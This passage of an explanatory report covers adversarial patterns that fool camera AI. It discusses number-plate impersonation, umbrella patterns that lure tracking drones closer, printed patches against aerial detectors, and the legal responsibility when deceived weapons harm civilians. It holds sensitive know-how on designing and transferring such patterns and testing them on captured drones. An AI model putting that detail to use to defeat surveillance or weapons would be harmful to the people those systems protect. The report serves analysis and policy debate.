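| The owner sees the evidence and appeals | Yes, if someone then looks at the picture | Only with other proof, such as where the car was | Comes after the stop |

An authority issuing a fine has time for all of these checks except the dispatcher's, which does not apply, but it may still not make them properly. In 2021 David and Paula Knight, of Surrey, received a £90 fine for driving in a bus lane in Bath. Shah (2021) reported in *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman’s top* that the photograph on the notice showed no car, only a woman walking in a T-shirt with the word "KNITTER" on it. The Knights' plate was KN19 TER, and the strap of the woman's bag seems to have covered part of the word. A glance at the picture should have been enough to stop the fine. The couple could see the picture themselves,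 and the council agreed to cancel the fine, according to PetaPixel's *Traffic Camera Mistakes Woman for Car, Issues Ticket to Car Owner* (2021).

The victim can appeal, but she has to act on every notice. To challenge a bus lane fine in Bath, for instance, she needs the notice number, the registration number and a code from the letter, according to Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Challenge a bus lane fine*. This is a nuisance for one mistaken fine, but it would be a regular burden for 23 a month, unless the authority marks the registration number as impersonated and has a person examine every later record.

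After a live police alert, the checks have to happen within minutes, often while an officer is driving. Roseville requires a dispatcher to compare the photograph with the listed number and to ask the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. An officer must then read the physical plate aloud to the dispatcher. This procedure would catch an adversarial impersonation of a wanted car, because the number on the plate would differ from the listed one. San Francisco's procedure would also have cleared Green if anyone had followed it. Los Angeles requires officers only to "attempt" verification before a stop.

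A mismatch of make and colour should warn police that the plate reader made a mistake, but they may take it as evidence of a crime. In Green's case, the city's lawyers argued that a burgundy Lexus with a truck's number suggested stolen plates. In *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (Ninth Circuit, 2024), police made a similar inference without a camera. The state had issued a family the wrong plates for their Chevrolet, which were one digit off and belonged to a Dodge. A sergeant radioed in the number and concluded that the Chevrolet was stolen. About a dozen officers and a helicopter took part in the stop, and officers made the driver lie on the street and handcuffed her, her teenage daughter and a friend. An officer can reread the plate to tell whether a mismatch comes from a false reading or a false plate.

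No roadside check helps if the list is wrong. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, stopped the journalist Joel Feder in a test car. Someone in California had entered a stolen plate in the national database with two digits missing, and the shortened number matched Feder's, according to CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop*. Flock replied that an alert should be only one part of an investigation. An impersonation victim whose number got on to the list would have the same problem.

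### Privacy or lost evidence?

People who want to evade plate readers often say they are protecting themselves from surveillance. The cameras record every passing car, though nearly all of the drivers are under no suspicion. Los Angeles stores the readings for five years. CBS News found two cases in Kansas of officers using plate readers to stalk former partners. The Institute for Justice argues that police networks of plate readers violate the US Constitution, but a court upheld the one in Norfolk, Virginia, and the residents who sued planned to appeal. Supporters of the noRecognition project believe that a pattern that confuses the software gives drivers some protection without their having to wait for courts or lawmakers.

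Police point to the cases that the cameras help to solve. Besides the 337 recovered cars, the Los Angeles alerts led to 74 arrests in two months. Pat Yoes, president of the largest US police organisation, the Fraternal Order of Police, told CBS News that plate readers are especially important in abductions and other immediate threats to life. The British government also makes a road-safety argument. In *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* (2026), the policing minister Sarah Jones said that illegal plates "are not a victimless offence" and help criminals to avoid detection. She was talking about illegal plates in general, and a printed border around an ordinary plate may not count as one, but a speeding driver whom no camera can identify is just as dangerous in both cases.

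The two sides disagree about how much the cameras achieve. In 2025, an oversight board in Oak Park, Illinois, found no evidence that Flock's cameras had played a meaningful role in any local investigation, and the town ended its contract. The Los Angeles figures look much better, but they do not show how many of the cars and suspects the police would have found without the cameras.

The privacy argument is stronger for hiding than for impersonation. If a camera only logs journeys, hiding from it does not put anyone else's name in the log, but a driver who impersonates another car protects his own privacy by taking away somebody else's. Disrupting the plate reader falls between the two, because the reader may output a wrong number that belongs to a real car. A driver also cannot limit the pattern to the cameras he objects to. A pattern that works on a police network tracking everyone may also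 work on an average-speed camera outside a school, and it would work as well for a car thief as for someone with good reason to fear being followed.

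## Can a weapon that finds its target by camera be deceived?

Researchers have deceived three consumer drones that follow a person by camera, but whether a similar attack would work on a weapon is much less certain. Armies rarely publish tests of their targeting software, so the public evidence comes mainly from consumer drones, laboratory models and a Jeep filmed in the desert. The effect of a deception also depends on how much the weapon relies on its camera and whether a person looks at the picture before the weapon strikes.

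### What the camera does in a weapon

A missile or drone can navigate by camera, comparing the ground below with stored images to work out where it is. This lets it keep flying when jamming blocks satellite navigation. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian analysis of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, reports that American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s. A computer the size of a credit card is now enough, and Russia fits such a module to its Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones, according to the analysis.

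In target cueing, the software marks possible targets on the operator's screen, and the operator decides what to do. In *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a 2026 Radio Svoboda report on the Ukrainian army's use of AI, Мартищенко quotes a speaker who says the software detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a square around it, even if the pilot can't see the target.

In lock-on, or terminal guidance, the operator picks a target, and a tracker steers the drone towards it for the rest of the flight. Many of Ukraine's drones have this function, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment. His account appears in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian summary of a Business Insider report. Lock-on lets a drone complete its attack after losing the link to its operator.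 Russian jamming often cuts that link before impact, and a steep dive can break a satellite link even without jamming.

VTC News' Vietnamese article *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near the Russian-held village of Borysivka. Jamming had brought down two ordinary drones on their way to a warehouse. The crew of a third drone, a model called Bumblebee, locked on to the building and handed control to the software. The drone lost its link near the ground but still hit the wall. According to the manufacturer's documents, Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. Drones under full human control were still very numerous and caused most of the casualties.

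A drone that searches an area and picks its own target would be an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, but a drone with lock-on is not, because a person chose its target. Molfar and AIN write that Russia already uses weapons that keep homing after they lose contact, but they cite Ukrainian intelligence for reports of drones and cruise missiles that choose their own targets. Ukraine said that in its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. Both this account and the intelligence reports come from a party to the war.

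In September 2026 an expert told the Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that it was still too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons. He said a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own could make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Molfar and AIN see no technical obstacle, since existing hardware and software could already find and attack targets without an operator's approval.

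| Function | Who picks the target | Use in 2025 and 2026 | Result of a successful deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | A person, before launch | Established | The weapon goes off course |
| Target cueing | The operator, with suggestions from the software | In use | The operator gets a false suggestion or none |
| Lock-on | The operator, before the software takes over | Common on Ukrainian drones | The weapon loses the target or follows something else |
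| Full selection | The software | Claimed by Ukrainian sources | The weapon passes its target or attacks the wrong object |

### An umbrella against a tracker

Lock-on weapons and consumer drones that film their owners both use a tracker. The umbrella experiments of Xie and colleagues are therefore the closest public test of whether such a weapon can be deceived, although the researchers did not test any weapons. The drone flies closer when the tracker's box shrinks, to keep the box at a constant size.

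How close it comes follows from the geometry of a camera. An object's size in the image is its real size divided by its distance, multiplied by the focal length *f*. Suppose the drone starts following a person of height *H* from a distance *D*. The box then has a height of *f* × *H* / *D*. The person now opens an umbrella of size *U*, and the pattern makes the tracker draw its box around only a fraction *r* of the umbrella's height. At distance *d*, the box has a height of *r* × *f* × *U* / *d*. The drone moves until the two sizes match:

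r × f × U / d = f × H / D, so d = r × (U / H) × D

If the person is 1.7 metres tall, the umbrella is 1.2 metres across and the drone starts 12 metres away, a box half as high as the umbrella would bring the drone to 4.2 metres. The drone would stop there because the box would be back at its original size. To bring the drone to within half a metre, the box would have to cover only about 6% of the umbrella's height.

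Xie and colleagues therefore designed a "progressive" pattern, which makes the box cover less and less of the umbrella as the drone approaches and more detail becomes visible. In effect *r* keeps falling, so the drone never reaches a distance at which it would stop. They simulated the approach and optimised the pattern for all the distances along the way.

The researchers measured success against three distances. At 9 metres a person can catch the drone with a net gun, at 6 metres a projector can disturb its cameras, and at 0.5 metres a person can hit it with the umbrella. They first attacked their own drone, which ran trackers whose workings they knew completely. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, stopping each time when the box had regained its original size.

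They then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing what software these used.

| Test | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own drone, simpler pattern (four trackers) | 100% | 86% to 100% | 0% |
| Own drone, progressive pattern (two trackers) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting at 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo, starting at about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
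| HoverAir X1, starting at about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

The first two rows look more impressive than they are. Some of the trials started less than 9 metres away, so the drone was within net-gun range before the attack began. Seven successes in seven trials is also a small sample, since an attack that works 90% of the time would produce that result almost half the time. The collision column is the most informative, because every trial started much more than half a metre away. The simpler pattern never succeeded on that measure and the progressive one always did, as the formula predicts.

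The commercial tests are stronger evidence because real products flew under their own control. The DJI Mini 4 Pro's screen showed its tracking box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella while the drone descended and moved forward at 5 metres per second. The researchers also opened a plain black umbrella in ten tests, and none of the drones reacted, so the pattern caused the effect, not the umbrella covering the person. However, the two drones that collided had only about 2 metres to cover, and the only one that started at a distance never came within reach of the umbrella.

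Only one of the umbrellas deceived the commercial drones, and it carried a simpler pattern rather than a progressive one. Xie and colleagues had scored the patterns by the share of video frames in which the tracker's box shrank enough, averaged over lenient and strict limits. The progressive patterns scored 53.6% on the trackers they were designed for but 4.0% on others, while the simpler ones scored 33.9% and 13.1%. The pattern that brings a drone closest thus depends most on knowing the tracker. The successful umbrella had the best score on trackers it wasn't designed for, but that was only 18.2%. Attacks on road signs had transferred well between laboratory models but failed on production cars, whereas this umbrella transferred poorly in the laboratory and still deceived three commercial drones. Laboratory transfer rates therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether an attack will work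 on real products.

### What would change on a weapon

The patterns worked at up to about 20 metres, and some at 30 or 40. Xie and colleagues point out that 20 metres is also about the limit at which such consumer drones will follow a person. The limit depends mainly on how much detail the camera records. One police drone has a zoom lens that can read number plates from about 250 metres, so a pattern might work on it from further away, but nobody has tested this. The umbrella also has to face the camera, so the person holding it needs to have noticed the drone. In simulation, an error of 10 degrees made little difference, but one of 30 degrees weakened the attack considerably.

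Bringing the drone closer would also not help against most lock-on weapons, because they are already heading for the target. It could help against a drone that watches from a distance or drops a grenade from above. To protect someone from a drone that dives at them, a pattern would have to push the box away from the target or make the tracker lose the target. Earlier research on trackers attempted both, but Xie and colleagues tested neither on the commercial drones. In their attack, the box always stays on the umbrella, with the person behind it.

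When the pattern appears may also matter, because a tracker searches for whatever the operator marked. In the experiments, the umbrella opened after the drone had started following the person, so the tracker had no picture of it. If a vehicle already carries a pattern when the operator locks on, the pattern is part of the picture the tracker searches for, and could even make the vehicle easier to follow.

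A deceptive pattern also has little time to work on an attack drone. If the drone dives at 25 metres per second and its camera can make out the pattern only in the last 30 metres, the pattern has 1.2 seconds to take effect. To miss by 2 metres, the drone would have to accelerate sideways at about 2.8 metres per second squared throughout. A small drone can do this, so the deception is physically possible, but it would have to work at once and without interruption. A miss of 2 metres might save an armoured vehicle but not a person standing in the open.

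### Hiding a vehicle from above

Cameras high above the ground pose a different problem. In 2020 researchers at the Dutch institute TNO found in digital tests that a patch covering a small part of an aircraft could hide the whole aircraft from a detector. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patches outdoors for *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report from the American research organisation RAND. They put the patches on a Jeep and along its route, drove the Jeep through a stretch of desert with some buildings and dense foliage, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres).

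They designed the patches with full knowledge of three detectors. When they added the patches digitally to images from the data sets the detectors were trained on, detection rates fell almost to zero. The printed patches had much less effect. From 100 feet, they disturbed the box that the detectors drew around the Jeep, and in one example a detector reported two objects instead of one. From higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared. The detectors were not ideal for the test. None had learned the category "Jeep", and one often mistook the car for a building even without a patch. But all three usually drew a box around the unpatched car.

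A camera records less detail from higher up. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it records a patch 1 metre wide as 33 pixels across from a height of 30 metres, but as only 8 pixels across from 120 metres. From 7,600 metres (25,000 feet), the patch is about an eighth of a pixel wide. A longer lens restores some of the detail, but the attacker has no control over which lens the camera's owner chooses. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military surveillance aircraft operate. A pattern that large could protect a building or a parked system, but not a moving vehicle.

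They add that a hiding attack has to work in nearly every frame. At 30 frames per second, an attack that succeeds in 99% of frames would still let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to follow it. As with road signs, neighbouring frames are not independent, so the vehicle could stay hidden for longer than this.

### Decoys, tyres and painted aircraft

Both sides in Ukraine deceive each other's cameras, mostly by older methods. Ukraine has built wooden copies of its rocket launchers, and Russia has painted outlines of aircraft on its airfields. These decoys are meant to fool a person looking at the picture, and a detector trained on pictures of real launchers is likely to make the same mistake. An adversarial pattern fools only the machine, so if a decoy attracts a missile, we learn little about whether adversarial patterns work in war.

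Russia lays car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US military's Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. A person recognises it at once. If the tyres are meant to confuse a missile that compares its camera image with a stored picture, they meet the definition of an adversarial example, although no computer had to design them. Moore did not report how often a weapon had missed because of this weakness.

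Patterns that fool image-recognition software would become more useful to defenders as weapons become more autonomous. As long as an operator picks the target, a wooden decoy launcher is the better investment, because the operator would see that a strange pattern on the ground is not a launcher. If the weapon selects its own targets with nobody checking the image, a flat print that the software mistakes for a launcher would work as well as the wooden copy, and might be cheaper to make and move.

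### Are such attacks worth the effort?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects threaten American military systems less than academic research implies. Besides the size of the patterns, they give two reasons: the attacker needs to know a lot about the system, and cheaper methods often work better. They also could not reproduce some published attacks, and suspect that the original researchers had picked their best examples. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO-accredited air-power centre, takes the opposite view, though he offers no tests of his own. He argues that an opponent in war has the time, energy and ability to build such attacks, and that armies want to send machines to the places where the enemy has most control over the surroundings.

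RAND's argument about knowledge is the weaker of its two, partly because of an experiment in the same report. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that labelled 73% of a set of tiny pictures correctly, then attacked it five times with different amounts of information.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The finished model with all its weights | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
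| Only the design | 15% |
| Only the training data | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew neither the data nor the design did nearly as much damage as one who had the model. But the pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, the attacker could change every pixel digitally, and the researchers suspect that their data were so uniform that any substitute model would resemble the one under attack. Xie and colleagues found that attacks transferred weakly between their trackers, which is probably closer to what an attacker would find in the field.

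Captured weapons make the missing knowledge easier to get. The intelligence system in RAND's scenario analyses pictures from aircraft, and its model would presumably run on a protected computer far from the enemy. A lock-on drone carries its model to the front, and some drones come down without exploding. VTC News mentions two technical intelligence reports, apparently Russian, that described the circuit boards and chips of a damaged Bumblebee recovered at the front. Extracting the recognition model would be a further step, and encryption may prevent it. But an enemy who can get a captured drone working again can instead print several patterns and see which one deceives it, as Xie and colleagues did with shop-bought drones.

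Openly available models could also help an attacker. A small manufacturer has good reason to retrain a public detector on military vehicles, because that is much cheaper than developing one from scratch. If an attacker guesses which detector itYou used, he can start with a model similar to the target. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's number-plate border transferred between two sizes of the same public detector, with some loss. AI assistants wrote the code for that border, so programming skill is less of an obstacle than when RAND published its report in 2022, though attacks are still limited by what a camera can resolve from 7,000 metres.

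RAND's second argument, that cheaper methods often work better, is plausible, but the report's best measurements for it come from attempts to stop software from identifying people by their voices. An adversarial attack lowered the software's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while adding static lowered it to 56% and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The researchers did not make an equivalent comparison for cameras, such as a printed patch against a camouflage net. A net has the advantage that it also hides the vehicle from people and does not depend on the enemy's software.

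Bright metal reflectors placed on vehicles in simulated radar images reduced a detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, and retraining brought it back to 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an attack works only until the defender notices it, and that new software can reach the field within hours once it is ready. Noticing the attack can take much longer, because a vehicle that the detector missed leaves no record. They accept that this is the defender's main difficulty with attacks that hide vehicles.

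RAND expressly left out attacks that create false targets, which avoid several of the difficulties. The attacker can put a pattern on open ground, make it as large as he likes, and wait for a camera to pass at a suitable angle. The pattern only has to work some of the time. Suppose a detector reports 100 real vehicles a day and analysts can check 200 reports, so they check them all. If patterns add 900 false reports and the analysts can't tell which to look at first, they will check a fifth of the total and miss about 80 of the real vehicles. Zhang and colleagues describe this danger themselves, but note that each false target also gives the defender a training example.

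Targeting software can also mark false targets when no one is trying to deceive it. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* reported that, in a demonstration in October 2020, a military sensor company's software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Newer software is probably better, but the example suggests that an attacker may be able to exploit mistakes the software already makes.

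Molfar and AIN argue that a 25% error rate in fully autonomous weapons hardly matters if there are enough of them. Suppose that four drones attack a vehicle and each hits it 75% of the time. The vehicle survives 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, of such attacks. A pattern that halves each drone's hit rate raises this to 0.625⁴, or about 15%, so most attacks still succeed. These figures assume that each drone fails independently. If all four run the same model, a pattern that deceives one may well deceive the others, and the vehicle would survive far more often. An enemy would therefore gain most from finding a pattern that works against mass-produced weapons with identical software.

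### Two American test programmes

The US military's research agency DARPA has funded work on these questions since about 2020. Its first programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), looked for defences that hold against many kinds of attack instead of one. Its researchers published a software platform for testing attacks and defences against each other, a toolbox of known methods, and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places, taken from various distances and angles in varying light. Anyone can use this material to check whether a defence works on real photographs, but it consists of everyday scenes and public models, so a good result is only weak evidence that the defence would work for a missile's camera.

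The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), relates more directly to weapons. It aims to set up a team that attacks the military's own AI systems, including self-driving ground vehicles and drones, under realistic conditions. This would allow a comparison between an attack on a laboratory model and the same attack on a complete military system, which the public studies lack. DARPA has good reason to keep the most important results secret, because an enemy could use a list of patterns that deceive American drones.

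## What could a deceived weapon do to civilians, and who would be responsible?

A deceived weapon could attack civilians because its software classifies them as soldiers, or miss a military target and hit people nearby. Under the law of armed conflict, the side that fires is usually responsible, but lawyers disagree about when some of the responsibility passes to the side that created the deception. Nobody appears to have documented an adversarial pattern that made a weapon kill civilians, so the discussion relies on hypothetical cases.

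### Three cases

Suppose an army uses drones that find targets by camera and hold their fire when the software labels someone a civilian. The enemy sews patches onto its uniforms so that the software labels its soldiers as civilians, and the drones ignore them. If those soldiers then ambush the army's troops, the troops are the immediate victims. Civilians may suffer later, if the army stops trusting the label "civilian" and sets its drones to fire more readily.

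A pattern could also make a weapon target civilians. Kwik imagines an enemy who hands out patterned bags at a market, so that an automatic gun guarding the army's perimeter shoots the villagers who carry them. The enemy may gain a great deal, because public anger could turn the local population against the army and force it to withdraw all its weapons of that type.

In other cases the enemy only wants to protect himself. The crew of an armoured vehicle puts a pattern on it that shifts a drone's tracking box to one side, and the drone hits a house next to the road. The drone's operator had chosen a lawful target, and the crew did not intend to harm the people in the house.

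| Case | Who deceives | Who fires | Likely victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers labelled as civilians | The soldiers' own side | Nobody at first, then perhaps the soldiers | Troops who relied on the label, and later perhaps real civilians |
| Villagers labelled as targets | The army's enemy | The army's weapon | The villagers |
| Strike diverted from a vehicle | The vehicle's crew | The army's weapon | People nearby |

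The market case is probably the hardest to cause, because a small pattern has to produce one particular wrong label from many angles. A diverted strike needs only an error at the right moment, although researchers have not yet tested a sideways diversion on a commercial drone. So the diverted strike, in which nobody means to harm civilians, may be the most likely of the three cases.

### What the law requires

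Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The rule of distinction allows a side to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Perfidy means pretending to have legal protection, for example as a civilian, in order to win the enemy's trust and betray it. Ordinary tricks such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages are lawful.

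In the market case, the enemy violates the ban on attacking civilians by deliberately using the army's gun to kill villagers. The army did not intend to shoot civilians, so its responsibility depends on the precautions it took. If the army knew that patterns could deceive the gun and still pointed it at a market, it may have launched an indiscriminate attack.

The army also has to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. A programmer might implement this rule by stopping the gun from firing when the software's confidence is below a threshold, such as 90%. But a deceived model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so the gun may still fire at a civilian despite this safeguard.

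The diverted strike is judged mainly by what the commander expected beforehand. Suppose a drone normally has a 5% chance of missing the vehicle and hitting a house where four people live, for an expected loss of 0.2 lives. If protective patterns are common in the area and raise that chance to 40%, the expected loss is 1.6 lives. The law sets no numerical limit, but a commander who knows about the patterns has to take the higher risk into account, and it may make a previously proportionate strike disproportionate.

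The crew also has duties. Even a side that is only defending itself must take constant care to spare civilians and, as far as feasible, protect those under its control from the effects of attacks. Parking the vehicle beside an occupied house would be hard to reconcile with these duties if the crew knows that the vehicle's pattern pushes drones toward the house.

### Can a soldier betray the trust of a machine?

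The soldiers' disguise may amount to perfidy. The treaty prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, so the ambush is more serious than slipping past the drones. Kwik doubts that even the ambush would count as perfidy if the soldiers deceived only the software. He reads the rule as referring to a human enemy, since a machine just executes its program and cannot be deceived in the legal sense. The case for perfidy is stronger if an operator reads the label "civilian" on a screen and calls off the strike.

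The facts give this reading some support, because a person who looked at the patched uniform would recognise a soldier, and in that respect the patch resembles camouflage. But the reading also means that an army loses protection against this trick when it removes the operator. The drones hold their fire only because the law protects civilians. If the enemy keeps exploiting that restraint, the army has a reason to reduce it, whether the enemy deceived a person or a program. The ban on perfidy exists largely to prevent this, which seems a good argument for applying it to both kinds of deception.

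Kwik points out that the enemy usually cannot inspect the weapon's output, so he may not know which label his patch produces, and he may not care as long as it isn't "soldier". The software might even label his soldiers as Red Cross staff, whose emblem the law protects separately. An intention to abuse legal protection is easier to prove if he designed the patch to produce a protected label.

A related trick would make the software report dozens of civilians on the roof of a military building, so that the weapon cancels the strike as disproportionate. Using real civilians to deter a strike is human shielding, which the law prohibits. Kwik is inclined to think that using invented civilians isn't human shielding, because it puts nobody in danger, but he accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

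### When a countermeasure is itself an attack

If a countermeasure counts as an attack, the side that uses it has to verify targets, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions, just as if it had fired the weapon. Otherwise, only the lighter duties of constant care and protection apply. Kwik argues that this classification should depend on whether the side using the countermeasure could foresee violent consequences.

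Kwik starts from the legal definition of an attack as an act of violence. Lawyers now widely accept that a cyber operation is an attack if it foreseeably kills, injures or destroys, even though computer code is not itself violent. He applies the same test to adversarial patterns, such as stickers, which are not violent in themselves either, and sorts the cases by what the deceiver wants.

| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Is the deceiver attacking, according to Kwik? |
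|---|---|
| Hit its own side | Yes, so he must also consider civilians nearby |
| Hit civilians | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| Waste its shots on anything at all | Yes, if he can foresee that people or objects will be hit |
| Make errors of any kind | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |
| Ignore his soldiers | Usually not, though a broad definition of attack might include it |

Timing also matters, because someone who tampers with training data months before a weapon is in use can hardly foresee whom it will hit. That makes the tampering less likely to count as an attack. A person who has planted a backdoor and chooses when to trigger it has much more control.

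The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 expert restatement of the law, is more lenient towards the deceiver. He takes on the duties of an attacker if he intends the weapon to strike civilians or fire indiscriminately, but those duties stay with the army if he merely foresees that it will become indiscriminate. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, similarly describes a "parry", in which a defender redirects violence away from its target without choosing where it goes. On his view, the crew of the armoured vehicle would not be attacking the house. Kwik would treat the crew as attackers if they could foresee that the drone would hit civilians. He cites a parallel from the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb residential districts by mistake, although the British presumably wanted only to protect their military sites.

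Kwik justifies the stricter test on the grounds that adversarial patterns are hard to detect, so even a careful army may notice one only after its weapon has fired. This is convincing for a change to a few pixels, but less so for printed patterns, which people can usually see. The same argument also applies to older tricks. A good wooden decoy of a rocket launcher is hard to detect too, and anyone who puts one beside a village can foresee that it will draw fire. Unless that person also counts as an attacker, which would conflict with the long-standing treatment of decoys as lawful ruses, stricter treatment of patterns needs some other justification.

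The test also assumes that the deceiver can predict what a pattern will do, but the experiments on cars and drones suggest that he often can't. An army that tests its patterns thoroughly can foresee more harm than one that uses them untested, and so takes on more duties. The duty of constant care applies to both armies, which limits this loophole, but it does not require the careless army to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage.

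The deceiver also cannot carry out all the duties of an attacker. He can choose where and when to display the pattern, but he cannot call off a strike by somebody else's drone. Kwik therefore leaves the army with a duty to monitor its weapons and make them resilient, but only against countermeasures that it can foresee and identify. An army would be tempted to claim that it could not have foreseen the pattern, but that claim becomes less credible as more experiments are published.

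### Who answers for the deaths?

To convict someone of killing the villagers, a court would generally need proof of intent or knowledge. An operator who relied on the label "armed fighter" may have had neither. His commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The state that used the weapon may still be responsible and owe compensation if its forces broke the law, even if no one is convicted.

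Some governments think this leaves a gap that new rules should close. Others reply that the law already places its obligations on states and people, never on machines. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the UN talks on autonomous weapons had still not resolved the dispute.

Convicting the deceiver would depend on what he knew. Kwik admits that this is hard to establish and suggests inferring it from the technical evidence. For a printed pattern, the design files would show whether it was designed to produce the label "armed fighter" or only to hide whoever carried the bag. But the enemy holds those files, while the army holds the record of what the weapon detected, and each side has a motive to conceal its evidence.

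*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) supports a "glass box" that automatically records each engagement and stores the data securely, which would at least preserve the army's half of the evidence. An international body could request the records if it had good reason to suspect illegal autonomous operation. The records are meant to prove that people were in control, but if they included the camera image, they could also help investigators find an adversarial pattern.

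### A person as a fail-safe

Amoroso and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons need a person who can stop a mistaken strike. They cite experiments in which slight changes to a picture made a neural network classify a school bus as an ostrich. Because people do not make this kind of error, someone who has to approve each target should notice that something is wrong. The weakness is built into current deep learning and no simple patch removes it, so Amoroso and colleagues want a high standard of human control as a precaution.

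The dangerous error would be for the software to report a bus as a troop carrier, since a weapon would not be set to attack the ostrich in the example. The argument still applies to that error, as long as the person judges the picture independently.

How much a human reviewer protects civilians depends mostly on whether he examines the picture properly. Suppose a pattern makes the software report a civilian bus as a military vehicle in 90 of 100 encounters, and a reviewer who examines the picture properly makes the same mistake 5% of the time. He would approve only 4 or 5 of the 90 mistaken strikes. If he instead accepted the software's label without a proper look in 80% of cases, he would approve about 73 strikes, 72 of them unexamined and about one by his own mistake.

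People tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which is called automation bias. An explanation from the software may not help. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which a slightly altered picture of a truck was still labelled "truck", but the explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky. An attacker could presumably use the same weakness to attach a convincing explanation to a wrong label. It would be safer to show operators the plain image before the software's label, and to mix in test images with known errors to check that they are paying attention.

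Another objection is that an operator cannot examine a picture when a missile will arrive in seconds. Amoroso and colleagues accept this for purely defensive systems that shoot at objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, and do not consider them a problem. Attacks on people or vehicles usually leave more time before the weapon's final approach, but approval given then does not prevent a diverted strike. The operator correctly approved the armoured vehicle, and the pattern took effect after he had handed over to the tracker. The fail-safe would work only if he could still see the picture and break off the attack, which jamming often prevents.

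The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, also recommends keeping people involved because adversarial examples rarely affect them, but he notes that surveillance systems collect more data than people can examine. He adds that some sensors do part of the analysis themselves and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist by the time somebody asks for it.

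A requirement to keep the original image of every proposed target would answer part of this objection. If software proposes 10,000 targets a day and an analyst needs 30 seconds for each, 11 analysts working eight-hour shifts could check them all. But they would see only the targets the software had proposed. To find soldiers it had missed, they would have to check all the other images too, and checking a million images a day would take more than 1,000 analysts. A human check is much better at preventing wrongful strikes than at finding hidden enemies, and wrongful strikes matter more for civilians. If the image is too poor for anyone to judge, the rule on doubt points towards not firing.

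### Would machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

The legal scholar Hughes concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use deep learning to recognise targets unless developers can make it explainable and able to understand context. He accepts that deep learning could comply with the law in some very narrow circumstances. Besides adversarial examples, he objects that a network can appear to work well while relying on the wrong features, and nobody may notice until conditions change. Even when a network labels a target correctly, it can miss the context, and whether an attack is lawful often depends on what people are doing. A soldier who is surrendering looks much like one who is not, and a school can become a military objective if troops use it as a headquarters.

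The opposing view is that machines could spare civilians whom soldiers would kill. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot doesn't act out of fear or revenge, and that it can wait for certainty because it has no life of its own to protect. Amoroso and colleagues call it speculation that autonomous weapons might one day match or surpass conscientious soldiers. They add that a weapon that performed better on average could still make disastrous errors in situations its designers did not foresee.

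Adversarial patterns change this comparison, because an average from peacetime tests does not include an enemy who looks for the weapon's worst case. Let *h* be the share of engagements in which a soldier wrongly attacks civilians, *m* the machine's share under normal conditions, and *a* its share when someone is deceiving it. If patterns are present in a share *s* of engagements and do not affect the soldier, the machine does less harm only as long as:

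(1 − s) × m + s × a < h, which means s < (h − m) / (a − m)

Suppose soldiers are wrong 5% of the time, the machine is wrong 2% of the time, and a pattern raises its error rate to 50%. The machine then makes more errors than the soldiers if patterns appear in more than 6.25% of engagements, or one in 16. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for any weapon. But they show how Arkin could be right about an unprepared enemy and Hughes about one who has studied the software. A machine might also help without making the decision, for instance by warning a soldier that his target may be a civilian. If deceived, it could fail to warn him, but it would not by itself cause a strike.

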